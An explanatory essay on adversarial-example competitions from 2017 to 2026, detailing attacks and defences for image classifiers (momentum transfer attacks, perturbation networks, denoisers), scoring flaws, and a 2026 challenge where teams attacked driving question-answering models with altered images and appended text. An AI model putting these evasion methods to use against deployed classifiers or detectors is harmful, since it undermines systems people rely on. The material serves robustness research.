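The method addresses a flaw in ordinary training on adversarial examples. When a network trains on single-step examples made from its own gradient, its loss can fall because it has learned to resist them, or because its gradient has changed so that the attack produces weak examples. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found evidence that the gradient changes in this way. Single-step attacks on an adversarially trained Inception v3 were more successful without access to the network. Examples built on other networks, including undefended ones, fooled it about 36% of the time, compared with 26.6% for examples built on the network itself.

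Their remedy was to generate some of the adversarial training examples on other networks, which stay fixed while the new one learns. Training cannot weaken these examples because it does not change the networks they come from. Half of the pictures in each training batch were adversarial, and their source alternated at random between the network in training and the fixed ones. At a budget of 16, the most damaging of a set of transferred attacks caused error rates of 44.4% on an undefended Inception ResNet v2, 34.5% on one trained on its own adversarial examples, and 27.0% on one trained by the new method.

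This network came first among 70 defences in the first trial round, with a score of 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, so anybody could attack it with full knowledge of how it worked, but most of the top defences in the final still built on it. In the final, the network on its own scored only 77.3%. The final used different pictures, which may explain a little of the fall, but most of it must be due to stronger attacks, since attackers had had two months to improve them and a copy of the network to test them on.

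### The momentum attack

TSAIL's attacks start from the iterated method. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argue that this method adapts too closely to its surrogate. It follows the gradient at each point wherever it leads, and may end in a small region where only that surrogate errs. They therefore keep a running total g of the gradients and step in the direction of the total:

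gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total starts at zero. At each step the attack calculates the gradient of the loss J and divides it by the sum of the absolute values of its components, so that steps with large gradients do not dominate. It then multiplies the total by a factor μ and adds the normalised gradient. With μ = 0 this is the ordinary iterated attack. TSAIL used μ = 1, which gives all past gradients equal weight. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, or 1.6 for a budget of 16 and ten steps.

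If the gradient for a single pixel value is 3, 2 and −1 over three steps, the ordinary attack raises the value twice and then lowers it, leaving it 1.6 above the original. The momentum attack uses the running totals, which are 3, 5 and 4. These are all positive, so it raises the value three times, by 4.8 in total.

Dong and colleagues tested the momentum attack on 1,000 pictures that all seven of their networks labelled correctly. At a budget of 16, with Inception v3 as the only surrogate, it fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of them, compared with 22.8% for the ordinary iterated attack and 28.2% for the single step. More steps made the ordinary attack transfer less well but hardly affected the momentum attack. They favour the explanation that steady steps carry a picture past the weaknesses specific to one surrogate. They also mention that the steps cancel each other less, so the picture changes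 more overall, which may help by itself. Their experiments do not separate these two effects.

An attacker with several surrogates also has to choose what to average. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' raw category scores, before their conversion into probabilities. With three surrogates, this fooled an unseen Inception v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses. TSAIL's attack in the competition averaged the raw scores of eight networks, four undefended and four hardened.

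Besides reversing the sign of the step, its targeted attack rounds the accumulated gradient to a whole number between −2 and 2, so some pixel values stay unchanged and others move twice as far as the rest. The team had seen no transfer in its targeted experiments and concentrated on fewer networks. It attacked two networks for 40 steps when the budget was below 8, and five networks for 20 steps when the budget was larger.

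### A network that produces perturbations

Team iwiwi, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, did nearly all the work before the competition. It trained a neural network to take a picture and output a perturbation to add to it. In each round of training, as Akiba describes in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, the attack network altered a picture and an existing classifier labelled the result. The training program then calculated how the classifier's loss depended on the altered pixels and, through them, on the attack network's parameters, and adjusted those parameters to increase the loss.

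The team did this with eight classifiers and maximised the sum of their losses. The attack network had a separate output for each of the 13 possible budgets, so it could learn a different pattern for each. It received both the picture and the gradient of the hardened Inception ResNet v2 as input. Training used 128 graphics processors, but the finished program took 76 seconds per batch, while the other four leading attacks took more than 420.

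The network's images looked unlike those of any other entry. It had learned to flatten fine textures such as fur and to add patterns that looked like jigsaw pieces. "Jigsaw puzzle" is an ImageNet category, and many classifiers gave the images that label, although nobody had set it as a target. Akiba thinks the attack was hard to defend against because it differed so much from the others. One participant re-ranked the attacks, giving more weight to success against strong defences, and this one came first.

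### The denoiser

TSAIL's defence tries to remove the perturbation before classification. A denoising network D estimates the perturbation in the altered picture x′. The defence subtracts this estimate and passes the cleaned picture x̂ = x′ − D(x′) to an ordinary classifier.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a denoiser in the obvious way, to make its output match the clean picture pixel by pixel. They tested it with Inception v3 on attacks at a budget of 16. The denoiser reduced the average difference from the clean picture by more than 60%, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly lower than the 14.4% without any denoiser. The remaining perturbation was small in the pixels but grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, until it was almost as harmful as before.

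They therefore changed what the denoiser had to match. A classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers at each of its layers, and the later lists, called features, reflect what is in the picture more than the exact pixel values. The new loss compares these features for the cleaned picture and the original picture x:

L = ‖ f(x̂) − f(x) ‖₁

Here f gives the features at the classifier's last convolutional layer, just before the part that scores the categories. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all features. Training adjusts only the denoiser and needs no labels.

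With this loss, accuracy on the same attacks rose to 67.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 76.7% to 76.1%. On attacks transferred from Inception v4, which was not used in training, the classifier scored 71.8% with the denoiser and 41.0% without it. The cleaned pictures contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The denoiser removed part of the attack and added a perturbation of its own that helped the classifier. In all these tests the attackers may have known the classifier, but they did not know about the denoiser.

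For the competition, TSAIL trained on 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterated attacks on several networks at once. It gave each of four classifiers its own denoiser and averaged the classifiers' category scores. Two of the four had been hardened by ensemble adversarial training, and this weakens a claim in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that defences using the method held up better against the worst attack. The paper supports the claim by contrasting Moraes's 53.6% with the 11.8% of TSAIL, the winner, although both used the method. The baseline, which used only ensemble adversarial training, scored 1.9% against its worst opponent.

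### Random resizing and padding

Team iyswim took the published Inception ResNet v2 and added two random operations before it. According to *NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*, the team's code page, the defence first enlarges the picture from 299 pixels square to a random size between 310 and 330. It then places the result at a random position in a frame 331 pixels square and fills the border with zeros. This gives 3,794 combinations of size and position. The submitted program also mirrored the picture half the time and averaged the network's answers over 30 random draws.

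The idea is that an iterated attack fits its perturbation closely to the network's parameters, so even a slight stretch or shift may spoil the fit. The operations require no training and hardly affect the classification of clean pictures. They raised the network's mean score from 77.3% to 92.4% and its worst-opponent score from 1.9% to 25.2%. Moraes also started from this network, but his defence altered each picture at random before classifying it. It took 17 seconds per batch, no longer than the bare network.

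Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who entered as erko, put a median filter in front of several hardened networks. The filter replaces each pixel value with the median of a 2-by-2 neighbourhood. His own tests, at a budget of 16, suggest why such simple operations did so well. When the attacker used the same four hardened networks as surrogates, the defence mislabelled 100% of the pictures without the filter and 39% with it. When the attacker used seven undefended networks instead, the filter raised the error rate from 29% to 35%. The filter protected the networks from an attacker who had guessed them correctly but didn't know about the filter, without making them more robust in general.

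### Guessing the opponent

Such guesses were common. Hardening a network for ImageNet took more computing power than most teams had, so defenders used the few hardened networks that were publicly available. Attackers knew this, and Sharma and colleagues report that TSAIL chose its surrogates mainly by how likely defenders were to use them.

Both attacks and defences used the published Inception ResNet v2. It was among the surrogates of the non-targeted attacks that placed first, second, fourth and fifth, and was part of the defences that placed first, second, fourth, 23rd and 24th. When one of these attacks faced one of these defences, the attacker already had a central part of the "unknown" classifier, but did not know the defence's preprocessing, any other networks it used, or how it combined their answers.

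A correct guess helped an attack a great deal. When Dong and colleagues used six other networks as surrogates, the momentum attack fooled this network on only 23.3% of pictures, with a budget of 16. In the final, one attack fooled the same network on 98% of pictures, although the average budget was only 10. The two tests used different pictures and perhaps different attacks, but by far the most likely explanation for the gap is that the attack in the final included this network among its surrogates.

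The targeted scores probably depended even more on guessing. TSAIL's 40.2% is equivalent to hitting every target against 42 defences and none against the other 63. The team had found that its targeted examples did not transfer, so most of its points presumably came from defences that contained a network it had attacked.

Real systems often build on public networks too, and a real attacker would make the same guesses, so the results are good evidence about attacks on such systems. They are much weaker evidence about attacks on a classifier that its owner has trained privately. Against such a classifier, the attacks would probably have scored well below 78% and 40%.

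### What the format gave away

Each time a defence ran, it received 100 pictures that the same attack had altered with the same budget. It could therefore use the whole batch to infer the kind of attack and adapt to it. The defence by toshi-k used statistics of the batch to choose between two modes, both built on the published Inception ResNet v2. One mode averaged eight predictions, made on the picture it received and on copies mirrored or shifted by a fraction of a pixel. This mode worked better when the attacker had used Inception ResNet v2 as a surrogate. The other averaged two predictions and worked better in all other cases.

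This broke no rule, and toshi-k mentions another contestant with a similar idea. But a deployed classifier seldom receives 100 pictures in a row from one attacker, so the second mode of defence would often be the wrong one, or there would be no way to choose between the modes. The defence came 23rd, so the trick did not distort the top of the ranking. The following year, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* required classifiers to be deterministic and to treat each picture separately, which excluded both batch statistics and random resizing.

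Teams could also enter both an attack and a defence, which might have helped each other. The attack could hide a faint signature in its pictures, within the budget, that told the same team's defence the correct label. Or the defence could recognise the signature and answer wrongly to earn points for the attack. The organisers' report contains no rule against this. Akiba describes the scores as based on other teams' programs, which would have prevented it, but the published formulas use one common pool of opponents and do not exclude pairs from the same team.

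Collusion between a team's own attacks and defence could not have decided the defence track. An attack that deliberately spared its team's defence could add at most 5,000 of 725,000 points, or 0.7 percentage points, to the defence's score. A team with an attack on each track could have gained 1.4 percentage points, but TSAIL's defence won by 3.0. In the non-targeted attack track, a defence that deliberately failed against its team's attack could add up to 0.95 percentage points to the attack's score, about twice the gap between first and second place. Nothing suggests that any team tried this, but the organisers could have prevented it by not scoring attacks against defences from the same team.

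## How later competitions changed the rules

The 2018 competition repeated the 2017 format with few changes. Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, who had organised the first contest, joined Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, to launch the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD 2018). It was part of GeekPwn, a hacking contest in Shanghai, which announced the winners that October (GeekPwn, 2018). The three tracks were the same, the test images again resembled ImageNet and stayed secret, and every team could start from the code that the 2017 teams had published.

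### A larger budget and less time

Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, describe two changes. The organisers fixed the perturbation budget at 32 and announced it in advance, whereas the 2017 teams had to prepare for any budget from 4 to 16. They also cut the time limit from five seconds per picture to 1,000 seconds for 1,000 pictures, though on a faster graphics processor.

The time limit hurt the momentum attack that had won in 2017. Sharma's team kept its eight surrogates but cut its steps from 10 to 7 so that it would finish in time. This version came seventh in a development round. The team then switched to a network trained in advance to produce perturbations, the approach iwiwi had used to come fourth in 2017. It was probably iwiwi's own network, since it also made classifiers output "jigsaw puzzle". It had been trained only for budgets up to 16, so the team generated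 a perturbation of that size and doubled it, a crude method that won the non-targeted track.

Before submitting it, the team compared the attacks on the 1,000 practice pictures from 2017, at the new budget of 32. These are the shares of pictures that each classifier mislabelled:

| Classifier | Unaltered | Single step | Momentum, 7 steps | Perturbation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 3.1% | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
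| Inception ResNet v2, hardened | 3.5% | 15.2% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| NASNet, undefended | 1.9% | 33.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| TSAIL's 2017 defence | 1.7% | 18.6% | 69.9% | 100% |
| iyswim's 2017 defence | 2.9% | 14.6% | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| Two-bit defence | 10.7% | 26.7% | 60.4% | 98.0% |
| Dropout defence | 22.2% | 46.2% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

The perturbation network fooled the two best defences of 2017 on practically every picture. This does not show how much attacks had improved in a year, because the perturbation budget was twice the largest budget of 2017 and more than three times the average, and TSAIL had trained its denoisers at a budget of 16. Both defences also contained networks that the attackers had used as surrogates. All three attacks had the same budget, so the columns can be compared with each other, but not with the 2017 scores.

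The last two rows are the team's own defences. The two-bit defence keeps only the two most significant bits of each colour value, so a hardened network receives only the quarter of the range in which the value lies (0 to 63, 64 to 127 and so on). Perturbations of at most 32 can survive this, although Sharma and colleagues expected it to remove them all. A red value of 100 needs to rise by only 28 to enter the next quarter, and an attacker who knows the rule can push any value between 32 and 223 across a boundary. The team's own attack fooled the defence 98% of the time without trying to exploit this weakness.

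They entered a patched version that added random noise and gave the second most probable label whenever the most probable was "jigsaw puzzle". The label substitution raised its accuracy against their own attack from 23.8% to 42.0%. They acknowledge that this worked only because they knew exactly what the attack did.

The time limit also shaped the targeted track. The team had no ready-made perturbation network for chosen labels, so it returned to the momentum attack, which could run ten steps in the time allowed. In the team's tests, this attack produced the chosen label on 87.4% of pictures against the hardened Inception ResNet v2, one of the team's surrogates, but on only 0.12% against NASNet and none against TSAIL's defence. Resizing the picture at random before each gradient calculation gave 0.86% on NASNet in ten steps and 71.5% in a thousand, but no entrant had time for a thousand.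 Smoothing each gradient by averaging it over neighbouring pixels worked much better in ten steps, reaching 29.6% on NASNet and 62.9% on TSAIL's defence. The team could not explain why smoothing helped so much. The winning entry combined it with occasional resizing.

### One failure is enough

Sharma and colleagues call the format otherwise identical to 2017's, but the defence track seems to have had a new scoring rule as well. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), who describe the winning defence in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, call the rule "all-or-nothing", because an image counts as correctly classified only if the defence classifies it correctly under all 48 attacks.

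The results are hard to explain in any other way. The winner scored 50.6% and the runner-up, TSAIL, scored 40.8%. Every other defence scored below 10%, and many scored below 1%. GeekPwn lists the patched two-bit defence in third place, so it must also have scored below 10%. In the team's own tests, it had correctly labelled 63.1% of single-step examples, 44.2% of momentum examples and 42.0% of examples from the perturbation network. The final used different pictures and more attacks, but the defence's score would probably not have fallen so far if scores had been averaged as they were in 2017.

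Xie and colleagues also applied the rule to TSAIL's 2017 defence, using that year's five best attacks, a budget of 32 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The defence withstood all five attacks on only 0.04% of the pictures, or about 20. Without the attacks by iwiwi and toshi-k, it scored 13.4%. The defence had averaged 95% a year earlier, though the larger budget must account for part of the drop to 0.04%.

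The winning defence owed more to thorough adversarial training than to any new idea. Xie, whose random resizing had come second in 2017, now entered a single network that classified each picture once. During training, a 30-step attack with full knowledge of the current network altered every picture, at a budget of 16. Training took 38 to 52 hours on 128 graphics processors, depending on the network. The new idea was to add blocks between the layers that clean up the features by replacing those at each position with a weighted average over all positions in the picture. Against the five attacks of 2017, training alone gave 43.1%, adding four blocks gave 46.4%, and adding blocks throughout the network gave 49.5%.

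The network would have misclassified some of the attacked pictures anyway. Hardening reduced the clean accuracy of the version without blocks from 78.9% to 62.3%, so the gap between 62.3% and 43.1% is a better measure of the attacks' effect.

### Scoring by distance

The Adversarial Vision Challenge, held at the same conference as the 2017 contest (by then renamed NeurIPS), changed the rules more. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argue in their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, that resisting generic adversarial examples, meant for as many classifiers as possible, is much simpler than resisting examples made for one particular classifier. They therefore let attacks query their targets. For each picture it had to alter, an attack could submit up to 1,000 pictures of its own making and receive only the label the classifier gave to each, without probabilities or gradients.

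The organisers chose images 64 pixels square, in 200 categories, because training on full ImageNet would have excluded teams without much computing power. The three tracks drew well over 3,000 submissions, from 352 participants in the defence track, 96 in the untargeted track and 63 in the targeted track.

There was no perturbation budget. Instead, an attack had to find the smallest change that fooled the classifier, measured by the L2 distance:

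d(s, s′) = √( Σᵢ (sᵢ − s′ᵢ)² )

Here s is the original picture, s′ the altered one, and i runs over the 12,288 colour values. The competition report, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, gives these formulas for the scores:

Defence m: median(s in S) [ min(a in A₅) d(s, ŝₐ(s, m)) ]

Attack a: median(s in S, m in M₅) [ d(s, ŝₐ(s, m)) ]

S is the set of test pictures, A₅ the five best attacks and M₅ the five best defences. ŝₐ(s, m) is the picture that attack a makes from s to fool defence m. A defence's score is the median, over the pictures, of the smallest distance that any of the five attacks achieved on each picture, and higher is better. An attack's score is the median distance over all pairs of a picture and a defence, and lower is better.

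The rules assign a distance to outcomes that have no natural one. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, records a distance of zero for a picture that the defence mislabels without any attack. When an attack fails, AIcrowd records the distance from the original picture to a uniform grey one. If a defence gives no answer, the attack counts as successful.

Take an invented defence, five pictures and only two attacks, X and Y:

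| Picture | Distance for X | Distance for Y | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mislabelled from the start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 28 (X failed) | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The defence's score is the middle value of the last column, 1.9. If this were the only defence, X would score 2.2 and Y 1.9, so Y would be the better attack.

The real scores were of a similar size. The top three untargeted attacks on AIcrowd's leaderboard scored 1.600, 1.639 and 2.124. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as seems likely from these scores, 1.6 corresponds to changing every value by 3.7 steps out of 255. The grey picture is much farther from the original, at a distance of about 28 if the original's colour values typically lie a quarter of the range from mid-grey. The figure for X's failure comes from this estimate.

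### What the median leaves out

A defence's median distance is the budget, or largest change allowed, at which the attacks would fool it on half of the pictures. Scoring by distance is therefore closely related to scoring under a fixed budget, and both scores can be read from a curve of the defence's accuracy against the budget. The 2017 organisers chose a budget and measured the accuracy, while Brendel and colleagues measured the budget at which accuracy fell to one half. Their method avoids an arbitrary choice of budget, but the score still describes only one point on the curve.

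The ranking of two defences can depend on whether they are compared by median distance or by accuracy under a cap on the size of changes. Suppose the smallest distances at which an attack succeeds on five pictures are 0, 0, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 for defence R, and 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 6.0 and 6.0 for defence S. R has the higher median, 1.9 to 1.7. But with changes capped at 1.0, R labels three pictures correctly and S labels all five. With a cap of 3.0, R labels none correctly and S labels two. R is ahead only for caps between 1.7 and 1.9.

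R also mislabels two of its five pictures before any attack, but this doesn't lower its score. With the 500 pictures of the final round, the median is the average of the 250th and 251st distances when sorted from smallest to largest. A defence could therefore mislabel the 249 pictures with the smallest distances before any attack and keep the same score. This is a weakness in a contest where the main method of defence was adversarial training, which usually reduces clean accuracy. The second-placed defence team averaged several models mainly to regain some of that accuracy, although higher clean accuracy did little to raise the score.

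The organisers chose the median to keep outliers from dominating, which makes sense for scoring attacks. The mean of X's five distances is 6.8, and 5.6 of that comes from the distance assigned to its one failure, an arbitrary number that doesn't measure anything about X. The median almost removes the effect of that number, but it also penalises failure very little. X would have had the same score if it had fooled the defence on the fifth picture at a distance of 2.6. In the final round, an attack's score was the median of 2,500 distances, for 500 pictures and five defences, so the attack could fail 1,249 times without an assigned distance entering the median.

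Published figures from the contest do not always use the official measure, median distance. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the winners of the defence track report beating the runner-up by 11.41% in mean distance. This is not their official winning margin, because a few pictures that are very hard to attack can raise the mean without changing the median.

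The targeted track, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)*, used the same formula but accepted only the chosen label. Attacks failed more often there. When the third-placed entry could not find an adversarial example, it returned a training picture of the target category. For example, if the target label for a picture of a lighthouse was "pizza", it might return a photograph of a pizza. A classifier that labels this photograph "pizza" is correct, but the attack still counts as a success because the rules set no limit on the size of the change.

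The trick probably gained the team little. Two unrelated pictures tend to be farther apart than either is from uniform grey, so the substitute would usually have scored no better than an admitted failure. But anyone who computed a success rate from these results would have counted such pictures as successes, which is why a success rate is meaningful only with a limit on how much an attack may change the image.

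### Five opponents at a time

Restricting the opponents to the best five saved computing time and made attackers concentrate on the hardest defences. It also made the ranking circular, because attacks were ranked by their results against the best defences, and defences by their results against the best attacks. The organisers started with their own baselines as opponents and replaced them after each of two evaluation rounds. Between rounds, a team could climb the leaderboard by fitting its attack to the five current defences, then drop when the list changed.

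For the final ranking, the organisers ran every attack against every defence, at first on only ten pictures. They then dropped the weaker half of the attacks and of the defences, ran the rest on 20 pictures, halved both groups again, and so on until ten attacks and ten defences remained. They ran these on the full set of pictures.

The reason was computing time. With 100 attacks, 100 defences, 200 pictures and 1,000 queries per picture, the classifiers would have to answer two billion queries, which would take 925 days on one graphics processor at the permitted 40 milliseconds each. Successive halving reduces this to at most 82 days, including about 46 for the first round.

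Brendel and colleagues say that the circularity does not affect the final evaluation, because everyone meets everyone. They are right about the opponents, but the first cut was based on very little evidence. It used ten pictures, so the median distance for a given attack and defence depended on the fifth and sixth smallest values. A leading entry was unlikely to be eliminated that early, but the order of entries in the middle of the field must have depended a good deal on luck.

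### Classifiers without memory or chance

Each defence had to be stateless, meaning that it classified each picture without using any record of earlier ones. Without this rule, a classifier could store the original picture from which an attack starts, along with its label, and give the same label to every altered copy that followed. The organisers planned to check that a model's answers did not depend on what it had seen before.

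Defences also had to be deterministic, giving the same label to the same picture every time. The winning attacks searched for the exact point at which the label changes, and a classifier that answers partly at random can mislead such a search without being any harder to fool. Brendel and colleagues say that such noise easily defeats most existing attacks, and they did not want to mistake it for robustness. The rule still allowed noise that never changed, which one of their baseline models used.

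Both rules make sense for measuring how robust a classifier is, but they don't account for detection. The operator of a real service may well notice 1,000 nearly identical pictures arriving in a row and block the sender. The challenge therefore measures what an attacker can do with 1,000 queries when nobody monitors them.

### What the queries were good for

Most leading attacks still relied mainly on transfer from surrogates. The winning untargeted entry, by Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, ran two attack methods on each of 11 surrogates, which gave 22 directions in which to change a picture. It used its queries to find how far to go in each direction. It enlarged a small step until the label changed, then repeatedly halved the interval between the last failure and the first success. For example, if the classifier was right at distance 2 and wrong at distance 4, the next query was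 at 3. It then kept the best of the 22 results and tried small random moves to bring it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

An attacker who can query the classifier can try all of these directions and keep the best, so the classifier has to withstand every one. Without queries, the attacker must choose one direction in advance. Rony and Hafemann found that adversarially trained surrogates gave better directions than ordinary ones.

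Others improved the random search. Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, second in the untargeted track, searched over 300 numbers instead of 12,288 by drawing coarse noise on a 10-by-10 grid and enlarging it to cover the middle of the picture. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, second in the targeted track, preferred smooth noise because it should be more likely to survive the denoisers and random resizing used in the best defences of 2017, which tend to remove fine patterns.

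All three winning defences used adversarial training. The first-placed team, Petuum-CMU, trained its networks on a sum of two terms:

ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max(x′ near x) ℓ(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss ℓ on the clean picture x with label y. The second measures how much the network's output f can change when x moves to a nearby x′, whether or not the label was right to begin with. The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The team combined three such networks.

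After the contest, the organisers tested the three winning defences with four gradient-based attacks that had full access to each model, which the rules had not allowed. The winners had been far more robust than the baseline models against attacks restricted to queries, but most of this lead disappeared when the attacks had full access. The remaining lead suggests that the defences did more than hide information from the attackers, although a better attack might have eliminated it.

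With only 1,000 labels per picture, the winning attacks came much closer than the baseline attacks to the results of the full-access attacks. Brendel and colleagues conclude that nobody should consider a deployed system safe merely because it hides its parameters or limits queries. The evidence supports this conclusion for the small pictures and academic models used in this contest.

### Contests of 2025 and 2026

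Some recent contests have kept the hidden opponents but replaced the pixel cap with a penalty for visible changes. One of them is AADD-2025, which *ARMOR++* (2026) describes as a grand challenge of the ACM Multimedia conference. Teams altered faces generated by AI so that detectors would take them for real photographs. *MIG-COW* (2026), which presents an attack for this task, gives the official score:

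Σ(C) Σ(k) SSIM(Iₖ, Iₖ′) · [ C(Iₖ′) = real ]

C runs over the detectors, some of which were hidden from the attackers, and k runs over the pictures. SSIM measures visual similarity and equals 1 for identical pictures. With only two labels, targeted and non-targeted attacks are the same, because the only wrong label is the target. An attack that fools 80% of the detectors at a similarity of 0.9 scores the same as one that fools 90% at a similarity of 0.8. An unaltered fake has a similarity of 1, so it scores points whenever a detector takes it for a real face. The two detectors that the organisers supplied to attackers made no such mistakes on the 1,403 fakes in the set, but the hidden ones may have.

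Another deepfake contest brought back the arrangement of 2017, in which contestants serve as each other's opponents. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports how one entry fared. It evaded the organisers' detectors 90.2% of the time and those of other participants 57.6% of the time. Its authors suspect that the organisers' detectors had relatives among the 12 networks they had attacked. The official rule gives the participants' detectors more weight:

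score = quality × (0.7 × 0.5762 + 0.3 × 0.9019) = 0.6188 × 0.6739 ≈ 0.417

Quality here reflects how well the altered face keeps its features and identity. The same pictures would have scored 0.558 on the organisers' detectors alone. A contest that tests attacks only on detectors the organisers choose may therefore considerably overstate how well the attacks work, if contestants can guess which detectors those will be.

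A 2026 challenge at the computer-vision conference CVPR allows a rough before-and-after comparison. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes how 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about driving scenes. Teams could alter each scene's six camera pictures and append text to the questions. There was no defence track. In the first phase, teams attacked a known model, DriveLM-Agent. The second phase used new scenes and averaged the scores on DriveLM-Agent and a hidden model, Dolphins.

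For each question, a language model rated the correctness of the answer from 0 to 100, and the attack received

(100 − rating) × S × 0.99ˣ

where S is the average similarity of the six pictures to the originals and x the number of characters added to the question. A suffix of 69 characters halves the score, which is why several of the leading teams left the text alone. These are the five best teams in the final ranking:

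| Team | Phase I: known model | Phase II: known and hidden model |
|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS | 5th, 52.02 | 1st, 76.63 |
| team_tong | 18th, 40.87 | 2nd, 75.93 |
| WZBC_AbeLiuXL | 4th, 53.92 | 3rd, 71.19 |
| JNU_AdvML | 3rd, 56.13 | 4th, 69.26 |
| team_hymeng | 1st, 56.81 | 5th, 60.63 |

The attack that ranked first against the known model fell to fifth against the hidden one, and the attack that ranked eighteenth rose to second. Two teams that had placed third and seventh in the second phase lost their places because they did not submit a technical report. Zhang and colleagues take the changes in rank as evidence that success against a known model does not guarantee the same rank against a hidden one. Their conclusion is plausible, but teams also changed their methods between the phases, and team_tong in particular adopted an attack designed to transfer.

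Oddly, all five scores rose when the task was supposed to become harder. Better attacks may be the reason. Dolphins may also have answered many questions badly without any attack, since the formula, like the non-targeted score of 2017, rewards every wrong answer whatever its cause. The leaderboard does not give separate scores for the two models. Because no score can exceed 100, MR-CAS must have scored at least 53 on Dolphins, but team_hymeng need only have scored 21.

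## Why a ranking depends on who entered

The full result of a contest like the one in 2017 is a table with a row for each defence and a column for each attack. Each cell gives the share of pictures that the defence labelled correctly under that attack. A defence's mean score is the average of its row. Every attack has the same weight in that average, even if it is a copy of another, so teams can change each other's ranks by which attacks they enter.

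### Copies of a weak attack

In an invented example, defences P and Q face one weak attack and one strong one:

| Defence | Weak attack | Strong attack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98% | 10% | 54% |
| Q | 85% | 55% | 70% |

Q leads by 16 points. Now suppose that nine teams enter the weak attack instead of one. P's mean becomes (9 × 98 + 10) / 10 = 89.2% and Q's becomes (9 × 85 + 55) / 10 = 82.0%, so P leads, although neither defence has changed and nobody has invented a new attack. With n copies of the weak attack, P's lead in percentage points is

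(13n − 45) / (n + 1)

because P does 13 points better than Q on each copy and 45 points worse on the strong attack. With three copies Q is still ahead, by 77.5% to 76.0%. With four, P is ahead by 80.4% to 79.0%. In general P leads whenever weak attacks make up more than 45/58, or about 78%, of the pool.

The choice of attack pool can reverse the order of two defences only if each is better than the other against some attacks. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which averages are enough to reconstruct every result, because each cell equals the skill of its row minus the difficulty of its column. The example is far from this case. P's mean is 8 points below the overall mean of 62%, and the two defences average 91.5% on the weak attack, so the averages predict 83.5% for P on that attack and 99.5% for Q. The true figures are 98% for P and 85%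 for Q, the opposite order.

Even a near-copy of a task can change the ranking. Balduzzi et al. give an example with three programs that average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. When they add a fourth task, a slight variant of the third, the averages become 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking.

Near-copies were common in 2017, when many defences contained the published Inception ResNet v2. The defence in 23rd place started from an example program built around that network, according to its code page, *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack*. More copies of a single attack could have changed the ranking. TSAIL's winning defence finished 59,033 points ahead of Moraes's, but it labelled only 592 pictures correctly under the attack that damaged it most, while Moraes's labelled at least 2,679 correctly under every attack. Each extra copy of that most damaging attack would have cut TSAIL's lead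 by at least 2,087 points, so 29 more copies would have put Moraes ahead.

The ranking in the non-targeted track depended much more on which defences were entered. TSAIL's attack won by 2,514 points, but it fooled one defence on only 682 pictures, whereas Sangxia Huang's fooled every defence on at least 1,706. If three more copies of that defence had been entered, Huang would have won.

### Counting strong opponents for more

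Copies of an attack do not change the worst-opponent score, so P scores 10% and Q 55% however many teams enter the weak attack. Dong and colleagues also criticise DeepSec, an earlier benchmark, for scoring a defence by its average over attacks. But the worst-opponent score assumes that the attacker will find the most damaging attack and use it every time. It also depends on a single column, which may hold an attack whose author happened to guess the network inside that defence. A second defence with the same weakness would score better if nobody guessed its network.

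A less drastic method keeps all the columns but gives more weight to success against strong opponents. It borrows its idea from PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more than a link from an obscure one. In a simple version for attacks and defences, each entry gets a weight w according to two rules:

w(attack a) is proportional to Σ(d) w(d) · [1 − S(d, a)]

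w(defence d) is proportional to Σ(a) w(a) · S(d, a)

S(d, a) is the accuracy of defence d under attack a. An attack gains weight by fooling heavily weighted defences, and a defence gains weight by resisting heavily weighted attacks. Each set of weights depends on the other, so both are recalculated in turn until they stop changing. If the two attacks start with equal weight, defences P and Q have mean accuracies of 54% and 70%, so they get 44% and 56% of the defence weight. Recalculating the attack weights then gives the strong attack 87%. After a few more rounds, the weights settle at 84% for the strong attack and 16% for the weak one, which gives weighted accuracies of 24.3% for P and 59.9% for Q.

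Copies matter less under this method, but they can still change the ranking. With nine copies of the weak attack, which together hold 56% of the weight, Q leads P by 71.7% to 59.0%. With 28 copies, P overtakes Q. Although each copy is weak, together they raise the weight of P, the defence that resists them best.

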